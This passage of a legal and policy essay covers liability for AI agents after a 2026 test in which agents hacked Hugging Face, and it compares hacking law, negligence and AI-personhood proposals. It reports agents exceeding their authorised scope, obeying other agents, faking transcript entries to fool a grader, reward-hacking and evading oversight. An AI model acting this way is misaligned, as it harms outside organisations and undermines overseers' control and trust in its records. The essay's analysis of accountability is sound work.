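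The attack is hard to explain without mentioning that false belief, so it is a strong case for the intentional stance. Many agents also knew they had no permission. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few agents refused to take part. METR found between three and six that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

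Other companies soon made similar disclosures. Anthropic said in late July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). Meta said that a "misconfiguration" during testing had let one of its models reach the internet and hack another company. Google followed with its own disclosure, according to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026).

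### A crime that needs a human intention

The best-known offence in the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and thereby obtaining information from it. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) has no doubt that a human who knowingly broke into another organisation's systems as these agents did would have committed a crime.

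Under the Act, a prosecutor has to find a person who intentionally accessed the computer. A company counts as a person, but it can normally commit a crime only through the people who act for it. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) that OpenAI would be liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face. The agents in the July break-in seem to have meant to get in, but the law doesn't regard them as people, and no OpenAI employee is known to have intended it. The Act assumes that a human intended the break-in, as Sokhansanj (2026) puts it in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*.

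Carelessness can't easily substitute for the missing intent. The Act punishes people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they first accessed the computer intentionally. Victims can also sue under the Act, but they have to show that someone violated it, which raises the same problem. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that neither the civil nor the criminal side of hacking law is well suited to AI agents. He doesn't think the agents act independently of the companies that create them, but the Act requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer.

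Former government lawyers disagree about how much room this leaves for a prosecution. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies were trying to break in, and that it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to them. Michael Zweiback, who once ran the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, thinks prosecutors have laws they could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly, but would have to decide whether to make an example of it. Sid Mody, another former cybercrime prosecutor, said it could "go a bunch of different ways". To use the hacking law as Zweiback suggests, prosecutors would probably have to persuade a court that launching such agents amounted to intentional access.

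Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He told AFP that a company would have to be at least reckless, which he explained as going ahead while "substantially certain the crime would occur." Lawyers, however, usually use recklessness to mean consciously ignoring a serious risk. That would be easier to prove, especially against a company that had already seen its agents get onto the internet.

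Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, told Congress in September that he wanted the bureau to pursue a narrower group, people who created such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He didn't want to punish people who had lawfully created something that a criminal later took and changed. OpenAI fits neither description, because it had no known criminal purpose and no criminal had changed its model. If the FBI follows Patel's remarks, it will probably leave companies in this position alone. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, spoke more broadly, saying that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law.

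*Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Weil warns that under current law, an AI agent may do something that would be criminal if a human did it, with nobody liable. This closely resembles a responsibility gap as Himmelreich defines it.

Someone who accepts stance-based accountability might want to convict the agents, since they had the intention that the humans lacked. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) finds this impractical. He argues that an AI system has no guilty mind in the legal sense, and would rather extend criminal liability for users and developers. Under other proposals, the law would treat an agent's aims as its company's intent.

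In the Hugging Face attack, it is also unclear who the defendant would be. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a single research model, and almost all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. A court could not punish most of these copies individually, because they had stopped running by 12 July. Punishing the research model instead would not distinguish the copies that attacked from any that refused. OpenAI has already deactivated and encrypted that model as a precaution, and it is hard to think of a harsher sentence that a court could impose.

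### Laws that don't require an intention to break in

Several other laws could apply to the companies even if nobody meant to hack anyone. Liability under these laws depends on how carefully a company behaved, what it made or what it told the public.

| Type of law | What someone has to show | Main difficulty in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking law | A person intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | The agents had the intention, and no known person did |
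| Negligence | A company failed to take reasonable care and so caused foreseeable harm | The victim has to sue |
| Product liability | A defective product caused harm | OpenAI had not sold the research model to anyone |
| Consumer protection | A company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly | The harm came from an internal test |
| Public nuisance | A company interfered unreasonably with rights that the public shares | Courts have little experience of applying this to AI |

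Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that the owner of a tiger is responsible for not locking its cage. The owner didn't want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could. Nelson stopped short of calling AI models tigers without locks, but thought the comparison was a decent way to approach the question. The same reasoning made the zookeeper a poor example of a responsibility gap.

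There is considerable evidence that OpenAI was careless:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI of suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents that were using such a board. The staff on call decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
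- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team repaired it and let testing resume, but the leaders in charge of the response didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating.
- OpenAI normally has software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It didn't run this software on these tests.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company also found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could make such attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer in this kind of test.

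In its defence, OpenAI can point out that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws, and that a test of dangerous abilities has to remove some safeguards to measure them. That explains why OpenAI let the agents attempt to hack things, but not why it left their reasoning unmonitored, since monitoring would not have made them less capable. The estimate about monitoring benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the software after studying this incident. A court would have to judge the company by what it knew in early July, but by then it had received at least three warnings.

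Although the hacking law may not apply to anyone, people at OpenAI could probably have prevented the attack with ordinary care, so there was little or no gap in moral responsibility. Any gap should also shrink over time, because each published break-in makes the next one easier to predict, at least in outline. This weakens Matthias's argument from unpredictability. Calo expects OpenAI to benefit from a lack of precedent that later defendants won't have, because it "shouldn't be so hard" to prove foreseeability once such things have begun to happen.

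A negligence claim still needs an injured party who is willing to sue. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said at the end of July that the company would not take legal action for the time being, and that lawmakers should consider how to deal with this kind of risk. In September, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of violating California's computer-access law. The group is asking for a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, not for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The California law applies to people who act knowingly, so the court may have to decide whose knowledge counts.

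### The dispute over "rogue" AI

Politicians, lawyers and journalists soon described these agents as "rogue". At an event in September, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called such language an attempt to shield companies from liability for what they had caused, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. Ferguson argued that when people tell a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that "audit trails tell the real story". Brinsa reported him as saying that the records show supposedly uncontrolled systems did what people had told them to do.

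METR's report, published a month before Ferguson spoke, shows otherwise. OpenAI had told the agents to use one particular flaw in one particular program. The agents discussed this restriction at length and made enormous efforts to get around it. METR's investigators found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task in the transcripts they checked for this.

Many agents followed instructions from other agents. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to the rest. METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, and 25 of them joined partly because of work that the agents had assigned or divided up. An OpenAI researcher suggested that this might be because the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations.

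Ferguson is right in a looser sense, because the records lead back to decisions people made. OpenAI told its agents to hack something, gave many of them tasks that none of its models had ever completed, and left out its usual safeguards. It also found that a training run that contributed to the research model had rewarded elaborate cheating, which became more common during the run. None of this means the agents obeyed, since a company can be to blame for building a system that ignores its instructions, just as a carmaker can be to blame for brakes that don't respond to the pedal.

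Ferguson's argument could help the companies. If a company is responsible because its tool did as it was told, then a log that shows an agent breaking its rules looks like a defence. OpenAI has more than a thousand such logs. It would be safer to hold the company responsible whether or not the agent followed its rules, and to use the records to find out what its staff knew and decided.

The agents also tampered with the records. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained a command or result that an agent had faked. The fakes METR found were all small experiments, easy to spot and meant to fool the imagined grader rather than people, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although copies of the same model had joined the attack. The model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view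 of whichever agent it was reading about. METR still had records of slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board, enough to show broadly what had happened. Relying on audit trails, as Ferguson does, requires logs that the agents can't alter.

Some academic work supports the claim that talk of AI agency protects companies. In *Agents without Agency*, a paper from the 2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status that people grant to one another, and sometimes to things, in particular social settings, rather than a property that a model has more or less of. Companies may therefore have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because this can move "accountability and blame away from corporations and/or developers".

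Timaite and Castelle's view, like stance-based accountability, starts from how people treat a system. Defenders of stance-based accountability ask whether treating the system as an agent explains what it does, while Timaite and Castelle ask who gains when people treat it that way. That is a useful question to ask of any company that describes its product as autonomous. Their argument shows that companies have a motive to encourage this treatment, but the incidents of 2026 are a better test of whether companies do so and whether it works.

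OpenAI's wording gives the theory some support. The company described the attack as a "warning shot" about agents that can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". This description is accurate, and it would also help the company defend itself against a hacking charge. But in the same document, OpenAI admits that it missed early signals and left out safeguards, and that the incident "should never have occurred".

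People who talk about rogue agents generally haven't excused the companies either. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, chaired the September hearing at which Ohm testified, titled "Rogue AI", and used it to argue that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. Calling an AI system rogue doesn't excuse its developer, just as calling a dog vicious doesn't excuse its owner, who is more to blame if they already knew about the danger.

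The companies' best protection against a criminal charge is that no human intended the break-ins. They would have this protection even if everyone agreed that the agents were mere tools that had malfunctioned, because prosecutors would still have to find a person who meant to break in. Raj's remark about the agents' intentions therefore doesn't show that the companies benefit from having agents to blame.

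### California's case against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The suit names the OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC, and relies on two of the laws that don't require an intention to hack.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices. He says the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. He also argues that OpenAI's way of developing models is a public nuisance because it endangers infrastructure, institutions and the public. According to Xinhua, he wants the court to order OpenAI to stop these practices and give up any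 profits from them. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, so the total would depend on how the court counts violations.

The complaint describes the agents in terms that Ferguson would presumably dislike. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta accuses OpenAI of developing models that "cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the software that monitors them. Bonta takes the intentional stance to make the company look worse, since the more cunning and disobedient its agents were, the less excuse OpenAI had for testing them without close supervision.

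OpenAI didn't blame the agents either in its first public response. California's AB 316 restricts the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said instead that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions.

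That argument may be a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue, but it wouldn't settle whether OpenAI was careful enough. American courts have long accepted that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. In 1932, a court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. The disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google might show that OpenAI was no worse than its rivals, but they might equally show that all four companies needed better controls.

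### Lawsuits or new rules

By the end of September, the FTC had also opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. It reportedly covers their controls on agents, their handling of consumers' data and the incidents in which agents left their test environments. CBS News reported in October that the commission had confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Ferguson's earlier views may make it harder for the FTC to bring an unfair-practices case. In 2024, as an ordinary commissioner, he opposed penalising Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the law on unfair practices requires proof of a substantial injury that consumers can't avoid. That may be hard to show for a break-in that exposed five datasets. A deception case would avoid this problem because it would depend on what the companies had told people about safety.

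METR's position in the inquiry is awkward because its report is some of the best public evidence about the attack, but OpenAI let its investigators in voluntarily and could redact what they wrote. METR says it knew its findings might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced some of its wording, though it stands by its conclusions. Companies may stop commissioning such reports if they come to see them mainly as evidence that can be used against them. A legal duty to keep records and hand them over would make investigators less dependent on the companies' goodwill.

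The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". He accused AI labs of seeking an exemption from liability and said he opposed giving them one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI, argues that existing liability laws work better than new rules. In October the administration's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm, shortly after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing.

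This policy works only if somebody can sue and win. The hacking law requires intent, which may be missing, and Hugging Face has chosen not to sue. When one company builds a model and another uses it, it may also be unclear which is to blame. California's suit avoids these problems, but it required a state official willing to bring it.

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gap. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Stanciuc says developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Liability would then depend on the care developers took rather than on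 anyone's intent, which fits the evidence against OpenAI much better. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would go further and hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It would cover an attack that no monitoring could have prevented.

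Other bills are about prevention. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, members of the House proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt AI models, and a separate bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful ones, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act, from a Democrat and a Republican in the House, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish standards for securing agents, as Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. A victim suing for negligence could also cite such standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

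## Proposals to make AI systems liable, and what they do to spending on safety

The bills before Congress would make people and companies pay for what AI agents do. Other proposals would put some or all of the liability on the AI system itself. This affects how much money victims recover and also how much a developer spends on making a system safe, long before any accident. An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect.

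### What a developer gains by testing

A developer is about to release an AI agent that has a 5% chance of causing $10 million of harm. Further testing, and fixing the problems it finds, would cost $200,000 and cut that chance to 2%. The expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) would fall from $500,000 to $200,000. Spending $200,000 would therefore prevent $300,000 of expected harm, so the testing is worth doing.

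If the law makes the developer pay for any harm the agent does, whether or not the developer was careless, the developer gets the whole benefit of testing and will test even if it cares only about money. But if a court assigns a share s of the liability to the agent, which owns nothing, testing saves the developer only (1 − s) × $300,000. When s is more than one third, that is less than the $200,000 the tests cost. If the harm happens, the victims go uncompensated for s × $10 million, because nobody pays the agent's share.

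| Agent's share of liability | What the developer saves by testing | Does it test? | Chance of harm | Victims' unpaid loss if harm happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | Yes | 2% | None |
| 20% | $240,000 | Yes | 2% | $2 million |
| 40% | $180,000 | No | 5% | $4 million |
| 100% | Nothing | No | 5% | $10 million |

When the agent bears 40% of the liability, the developer's expected costs fall from $400,000 (the tests plus the remaining liability) to $300,000 (liability alone). The victims' expected loss rises from nothing to $200,000, twice what the developer saves.

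The economist Steven Shavell analysed the underlying problem in 1986. A party is judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court orders it to pay. Such a party can lose no more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent larger harms, and it may take up dangerous activities that it would avoid if it had to pay in full. Shavell was concerned with people and companies that had too few assets themselves. An AI agent without assets can create the same problem for a rich developer if it takes over part of the developer's liability and can't pay.

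Making an agent liable instead of its developer can do more harm by encouraging dangerous activities than by reducing testing. If the agent in the example would earn the developer $300,000, a fully liable developer would keep it off the market, because the tests and the remaining risk would cost $400,000. If only the agent were liable, the developer would release it untested and keep the $300,000, while other people bore $500,000 of expected harm.

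The tests cost about $200,000 and lower the chance of harm by three percentage points, so on average they save the developer money only if the harm would cost it more than about $6.7 million. A developer that owned only $5 million would skip the tests even if it were liable for all of the harm, because it could not lose more than it owned.

The example leaves out other influences on a company's decision to test. A company may lose customers after a disaster, and if it expects to lose more than $6.7 million in profits from this, it will test whatever the courts do. It may also expect few victims to sue, which weakens its reason to test just as assigning part of the liability to the agent does. Public blame also affects the incentive to test, because customers who blame only the agent may keep buying from its developer.

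### An "electronic person" that pays for damage

The European Parliament (2017) raised the idea of "electronic persons" in a resolution on robotics, as one of several options for the European Commission to consider, and only for the long run. For the time being, the Parliament said, responsibility had to lie with a human. It also thought that the more a robot could learn, and the longer its training, the more responsible its trainer should be, which is nearly the opposite of what Matthias concluded about learning machines.

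The resolution didn't say whether people would remain liable alongside an electronic person, and critics feared they wouldn't. People could then let a robot do something risky, and the victims could sue only the robot, which would have no money. Waltermann (2021) notes in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* that Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant consider this the main way people could abuse the new status.

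Something similar happened with another kind of artificial person, the International Tin Council, which a group of states set up to buy tin and keep the price up. It ran out of money in 1985 and left large debts, and the English courts refused to make the states pay them. Courts can sometimes hold a company's owners liable, which lawyers call piercing the veil, but they rarely do. Bryson and her co-authors add that an AI system might have nobody behind it to hold liable.

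An AI system doesn't need a new legal status to be used this way. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, point out that in several US states an AI system can already run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The developer in the example could put $1 million into such a company and let it operate the agent. If nobody else were liable, the developer could lose only that $1 million, and testing would save it just $30,000.

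Defenders of electronic persons can reply that the idea was never meant to relieve people of responsibility. Thomas Buocz and Iris Eisenberger, whose work Gervais and Nay discuss, regard legal personhood as just a bundle of legal rules. They think the Parliament's proposal failed because it didn't make clear who would have which duties. That is a fair defence of the concept, but a law that left those duties unclear would give companies a reason to argue that the robot's liability had replaced their own.

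The European Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a fund to cover damage that insurance didn't. Either could pay the victims in full, but the effect on testing depends on what developers are charged. If every developer pays the same premium, spending $200,000 on testing doesn't lower it. Without testing, the chance of harm stays at 5%, and the insurer has to charge at least $500,000 to break even. If the insurer charges $500,000 for an untested agent and $200,000 for a tested one, testing saves the developer $300,000 on the premium, more than the test costs, so the developer will test.

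To set prices like these, an insurer has to check that the tests took place and estimate how much they helped. For a new kind of agent, it may have few past accidents on which to base that estimate. The insurer could avoid this problem by making the developer pay the first part of any claim, but in the example that part would have to exceed $6.7 million, or two thirds of the loss.

The Parliament left open whether developers would pay into the fund once, when they put a robot on the market, or regularly during its life. A uniform one-off fee would work like the flat premium. Regular payments could rise after an accident, as a driver's premium does, although a developer could avoid the increase by withdrawing the robot. The Parliament also raised the possibility of limiting the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who contributed to the fund. If the limit were low, even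 a developer with plenty of money would lose the incentive to test.

### Holding the AI and people liable together

Waltermann's main reply to the fear that people will use AI to escape blame is that the law can hold more than one party liable for the same damage. It already does so when one person carelessly injures someone and a doctor's carelessness makes the injury worse. Legislators could make an AI system liable without releasing anyone else from liability, though Waltermann does not argue that they should.

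Waltermann also rejects the objection that only "real" agents can be responsible, arguing that human agency is less real than it feels. In one experiment, researchers asked people to choose which finger to move, then magnetically stimulated their brains to make a particular finger move. The participants said they had chosen it. Other scholars argue that rules holding machines responsible would be too far from ordinary life to work. Waltermann suspects they could work, partly because people take the intentional stance so quickly.

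Whether this reply succeeds depends on how the law divides the debt. The Principles of European Tort Law, a set of non-binding guidelines that Waltermann uses, distinguish solidary liability from several liability. Under solidary liability, which resembles the American rule of joint and several liability, the victims can collect the whole $10 million from the developer. The developer may try to recover the agent's share, but it will get nothing, so testing saves it the full $300,000, whatever share the court assigns to the agent. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, so the developer stops testing once the agent's share passes one third.

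The guidelines favour solidary liability when two parties cause the same damage, and anyone who wants to divide the damage must prove a reasonable basis for doing so. Liability is also solidary when a person is responsible for an assistant who is also liable. This second rule would suit an AI agent working for a company, if the law allowed the agent to be liable.

Joint liability can seem unfair, as in the earlier example of a rich defendant with 1% of the fault who has to pay almost everything. This objection is weaker when the other defendant is an AI system, because the developer built the agent and decided to release it without assets, whereas a company doesn't usually choose the stranger whose debts it has to cover. Joint liability still can't make a developer pay money it doesn't have, so a company worth $5 million would go on skipping the tests.

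American courts that divide fault currently have no obvious way to assign a share to an AI system, because no state treats one as a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues let mock jurors assign fault to an AI, but a judge probably wouldn't. In some states, though, juries can assign fault to people outside the lawsuit, including some whom no court can order to pay. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned fault this way to the driver, who had already settled.

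If a state legislature made AI systems legal persons for some other purpose, such as signing contracts, companies in that state could also ask juries to assign fault to an AI system, which could reduce what the companies owe. State laws against AI personhood help prevent this, though their sponsors seldom mention it. A narrower law could instead provide that an AI system's share of the fault never reduces what anyone else owes.

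### Money in the AI's own account

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An AI system could have a duty to pay for damage without a right to vote, and nobody would have to decide whether it is conscious. One of the paper's models is maritime law, which allows a court to arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim. This helps when the owner lives abroad or hides behind shell companies.

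Arresting an AI agent would put less pressure on its developer than arresting a ship puts on its owner, because ships are expensive and a developer can often start another copy of the agent almost for free. The paper therefore also suggests a "digital peculium". In ancient Rome, a peculium was a fund that an owner gave a slave to do business with, and it capped what the owner could lose. In the modern version, an AI agent would need registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do.

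Suppose the AI agent alone is liable, and its developer has to put money in an account that compensates any victims and is returned to the developer if no harm occurs. If testing cuts the chance of losing the money from 5% to 2%, it reduces the developer's expected loss by $30,000 when the account holds $1 million. Testing that costs about $200,000 would therefore save the developer money only if the account held more than about $6.7 million. An account of that size would still leave the victims of a $10 million accident about $3.3 million short.

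The account can be smaller if the developer remains liable for part of the harm. When the developer and the agent each owe half, the developer already stands to lose $5 million, so the account needs to add only about $1.7 million. The account encourages testing only because the money can be returned. If the state kept it whatever happened, a developer would pay the same amount whether it tested or not.

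Large deposits are expensive. If the account earned no interest and the developer could earn 5% a year elsewhere, tying up $6.7 million would cost about $335,000 a year, more than the tests. Big companies could afford this more easily than small ones. But regulators accept such costs in other industries. American coal companies, for example, have to post bonds before they start mining, and get them back after they restore the land.

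The coal bonds also show how an account could help where ordinary liability can't. A mining company may have gone out of business by the time the land needs restoring, but its bond can still pay for the work. Similarly, nobody can sue the missing owners of AI agents, a concern raised in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, but a law could have required them to fund an account before launching their agents.

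Lawyers at Harvard have considered the same problem. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a framework by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain that borrows from medieval English law on animals. It sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them:

- Pomeranians are low-risk systems with an owner, such as a New York City chatbot that wrongly told businesses they could take a cut of their workers' tips.
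- Pit bulls are dangerous systems with an owner, such as one that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first.
- Foxes are low-risk systems without a clear owner, such as an open model that thousands of developers have copied and changed.
- Wolves are dangerous systems that nobody controls or answers for.

Farrar presents the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf problem. But those agents ran on the computers of OpenAI, which could be sued and had plenty of money. They were closer to pit bulls whose owner had failed to contain them. Calling them wolves could shift blame away from the company.

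Medieval authorities relied on killing real wolves, and shutting down a dangerous ownerless agent seems more sensible than charging it for the harm it causes. On the pragmatic view, however, there is a reason to keep some of these agents running. For example, people might come to rely on an AI system that settles disputes between other systems, and its owner might then disappear. If the system had an account, it could keep operating and its victims could claim compensation from the account.

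An agent might also escape its debts by copying itself and registering under a new name, as some failed businesses do. To prevent this, the paper proposes a register of agents, and the companies that provide the underlying models would refuse to serve any agent that isn't on it. The system would then depend on companies that a court could already reach. In one version, agents that supervised the offender would also face penalties, and the organisation it worked for would lose reputation.

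### Charging the AI's intentions to its company

Gervais and Nay would let courts treat some actions by AI systems as intentional while holding people and companies responsible for them. They argue that legal intent has never depended only on what someone was thinking. A court once enforced the sale of a farm even though the seller said he had been joking, because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Courts also attribute employees' intentions to companies.

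Gervais and Nay consider the intentional stance a practical necessity for dealing with complex AI systems. But they disagree with stance-based accountability, writing, "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target." They don't think explaining an agent's conduct by its goals makes the agent a candidate for blame.

Two experiments tested whether AI agents behave in ways that courts usually take as signs of intent. In the first, an agent had to build a piece of server software while the researchers introduced faults such as missing files and blocked permissions. In 50 trials, the agent often changed its methods and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The agents invented budget limits and other constraints, although nobody had told them to bluff.

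These are narrow tests, and persistence in a programming task is little evidence of whether an agent deserves blame. The bluffing is more relevant to the law of attribution, under which a company is generally bound by what its representative says within the authority it has given them. If its AI agent lies about a budget, the other side could hold the company to account without proving that any employee planned the lie.

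This approach would also remove the advantage that the user gained in Carro and Lagnado's stories by giving an AI vague instructions. Gervais and Nay argue that people who give an agent a broad mandate should be liable for more, because someone who delegates discretion takes the risk of how the agent uses it. If cancelling the growers' orders broke a contract, the flower wholesaler could not easily claim that its agent had exceeded its role.

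In the testing example, the AI bears no liability under this approach, but how to divide liability among people remains open. Gervais and Nay would consider what each party controlled. Developers would answer for how they designed and trained the system, and deployers for where they used it and with what safeguards. If a court assigned 60% of the liability to the developer and 40% to the wholesaler, testing would save the developer only $180,000, the same as when an AI bore the 40%.

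Unlike an AI system without money, the wholesaler can pay the victims and bargain with the developer. The developer's tests would reduce the wholesaler's expected liability by $120,000, so both would gain if the wholesaler contributed $50,000 to the cost of testing. The wholesaler could also make testing a condition of buying the agent. But the bargain could fail if the wholesaler couldn't tell whether the developer had done the tests.

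The example so far assumes that the developer is liable even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, it would owe nothing if it had done the tests a reasonable company would do. Testing would then spare it the entire expected liability, $500,000 × (1 − s), so it would test as long as the AI's share was below 60%, rather than below one third. Shavell likewise found that negligence gives people with few assets a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does.

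The drawback of a negligence rule is that victims get nothing from a careful developer in the 2% of cases where the harm happens anyway. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't remove the risk that AI agents pose to third parties. A court applying the rule also has to know which tests were worth doing, which the developer can usually judge better.

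In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes applying an existing rule for unusually dangerous activities to advanced AI. American courts hold people who use explosives liable for the damage even if they took every precaution, and Porcaro thinks advanced AI creates risks to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) also wants AI companies to be liable for what their systems do, including the catastrophic risks they create. Even the richest company couldn't pay for the damage from a large enough catastrophe, so the threat of liability can't be the only reason to take care.

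Gervais and Nay's approach is harder to apply in criminal law, because it doesn't transfer an agent's guilty mind to its company and so would not by itself satisfy the hacking law's requirement that a person intended the break-in. They propose prosecuting people who release a system while consciously ignoring a serious risk. This rule could discourage testing, because testing may give a developer the knowledge that makes it guilty, while a developer that doesn't test can plead ignorance. Gervais and Nay answer with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people who deliberately avoid finding something out as if they knew it.

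### Penalties for the AI itself

Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch argue that punishing AI systems directly is a more coherent idea than it sounds, because criminal law already punishes companies and sometimes convicts people without proof of a guilty mind. Convicting an AI might express condemnation of what it did and discourage others from building similar systems. But they conclude that the drawbacks and the legal upheaval would be too great, and prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, along with wider civil liability.

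Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor focus on deterrence rather than blame. They are mainly concerned with what they call hard AI crime, such as an AI trader manipulating a market even though its designers did their best to prevent it. The trader may not deserve punishment, but if it weighs the advantages and disadvantages of its actions, it will count a penalty as a disadvantage. They therefore propose a system of deterrence for AI outside criminal law. Their proposal uses the intentional stance to predict how a system will respond, which is the stance's best use.

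Gervais and Nay doubt that such penalties would have much effect, because AI agents can "shape shift" into other versions of themselves. They also say that the developer or deployer will bear any financial loss anyway. If so, that is a reason to charge those companies directly. Supporters of AI property rights, whom *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* cites, reply that an agent with its own money would have something to lose. That could work only if the agent tried to keep its money, and its developer largely determines whether it does. A developer that isn't liable has little reason to build an agent that tries to avoid penalties.

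Another reason for caution is that a penalty makes an agent safer only if obeying the rule is easier than hiding a violation. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have broken in to learn how a grader would check their methods. They responded to the threat of failing the test, as Nerantzi and Sartor would predict, but they did so by trying to get around the test.

Retraining looks like a more promising sanction, because it can change the behaviour that caused the harm. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* regards reform as perhaps the most important purpose of sanctions on AI, and compares a sanction to the feedback developers already use in training. To improve safety, the new training has to reach every copy still in use and the models that replace them. Somebody also has to test the retrained agent in situations the training didn't cover, because it may have learned to behave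 well only in familiar ones.

The court would also have to find the right part to change. An agent may combine one company's model with another's software and a third's data. Retraining the model behind the PocketOS deletion might have made it more careful with other people's credentials, but it would have left the powerful token where it was. An order may also be unnecessary, as when Uber rewrote its driving software after the Tempe crash without one. A retraining order is most useful when the fault hurts outsiders rather than customers, since the developer then has less commercial reason to fix it. The flower growers were outsiders, and the agent saved its owner money by repeatedly cancelling their orders.

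Retraining an AI after an accident comes too late to protect the first victims, unless the prospect of it makes the developer more careful beforehand. In the example, a developer that owes 60% of the harm stands to lose $6 million and skips the tests. If a court would also make it spend $1 million on retraining, it stands to lose $7 million. Testing then saves it $210,000, which is enough to make it test. The retraining order is nominally a sanction on the AI, but it leads the developer to test because the developer pays for it. If public money or the AI's own account covered the retraining, the developer would have no more reason to test than before.

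### Accountability within a fiction

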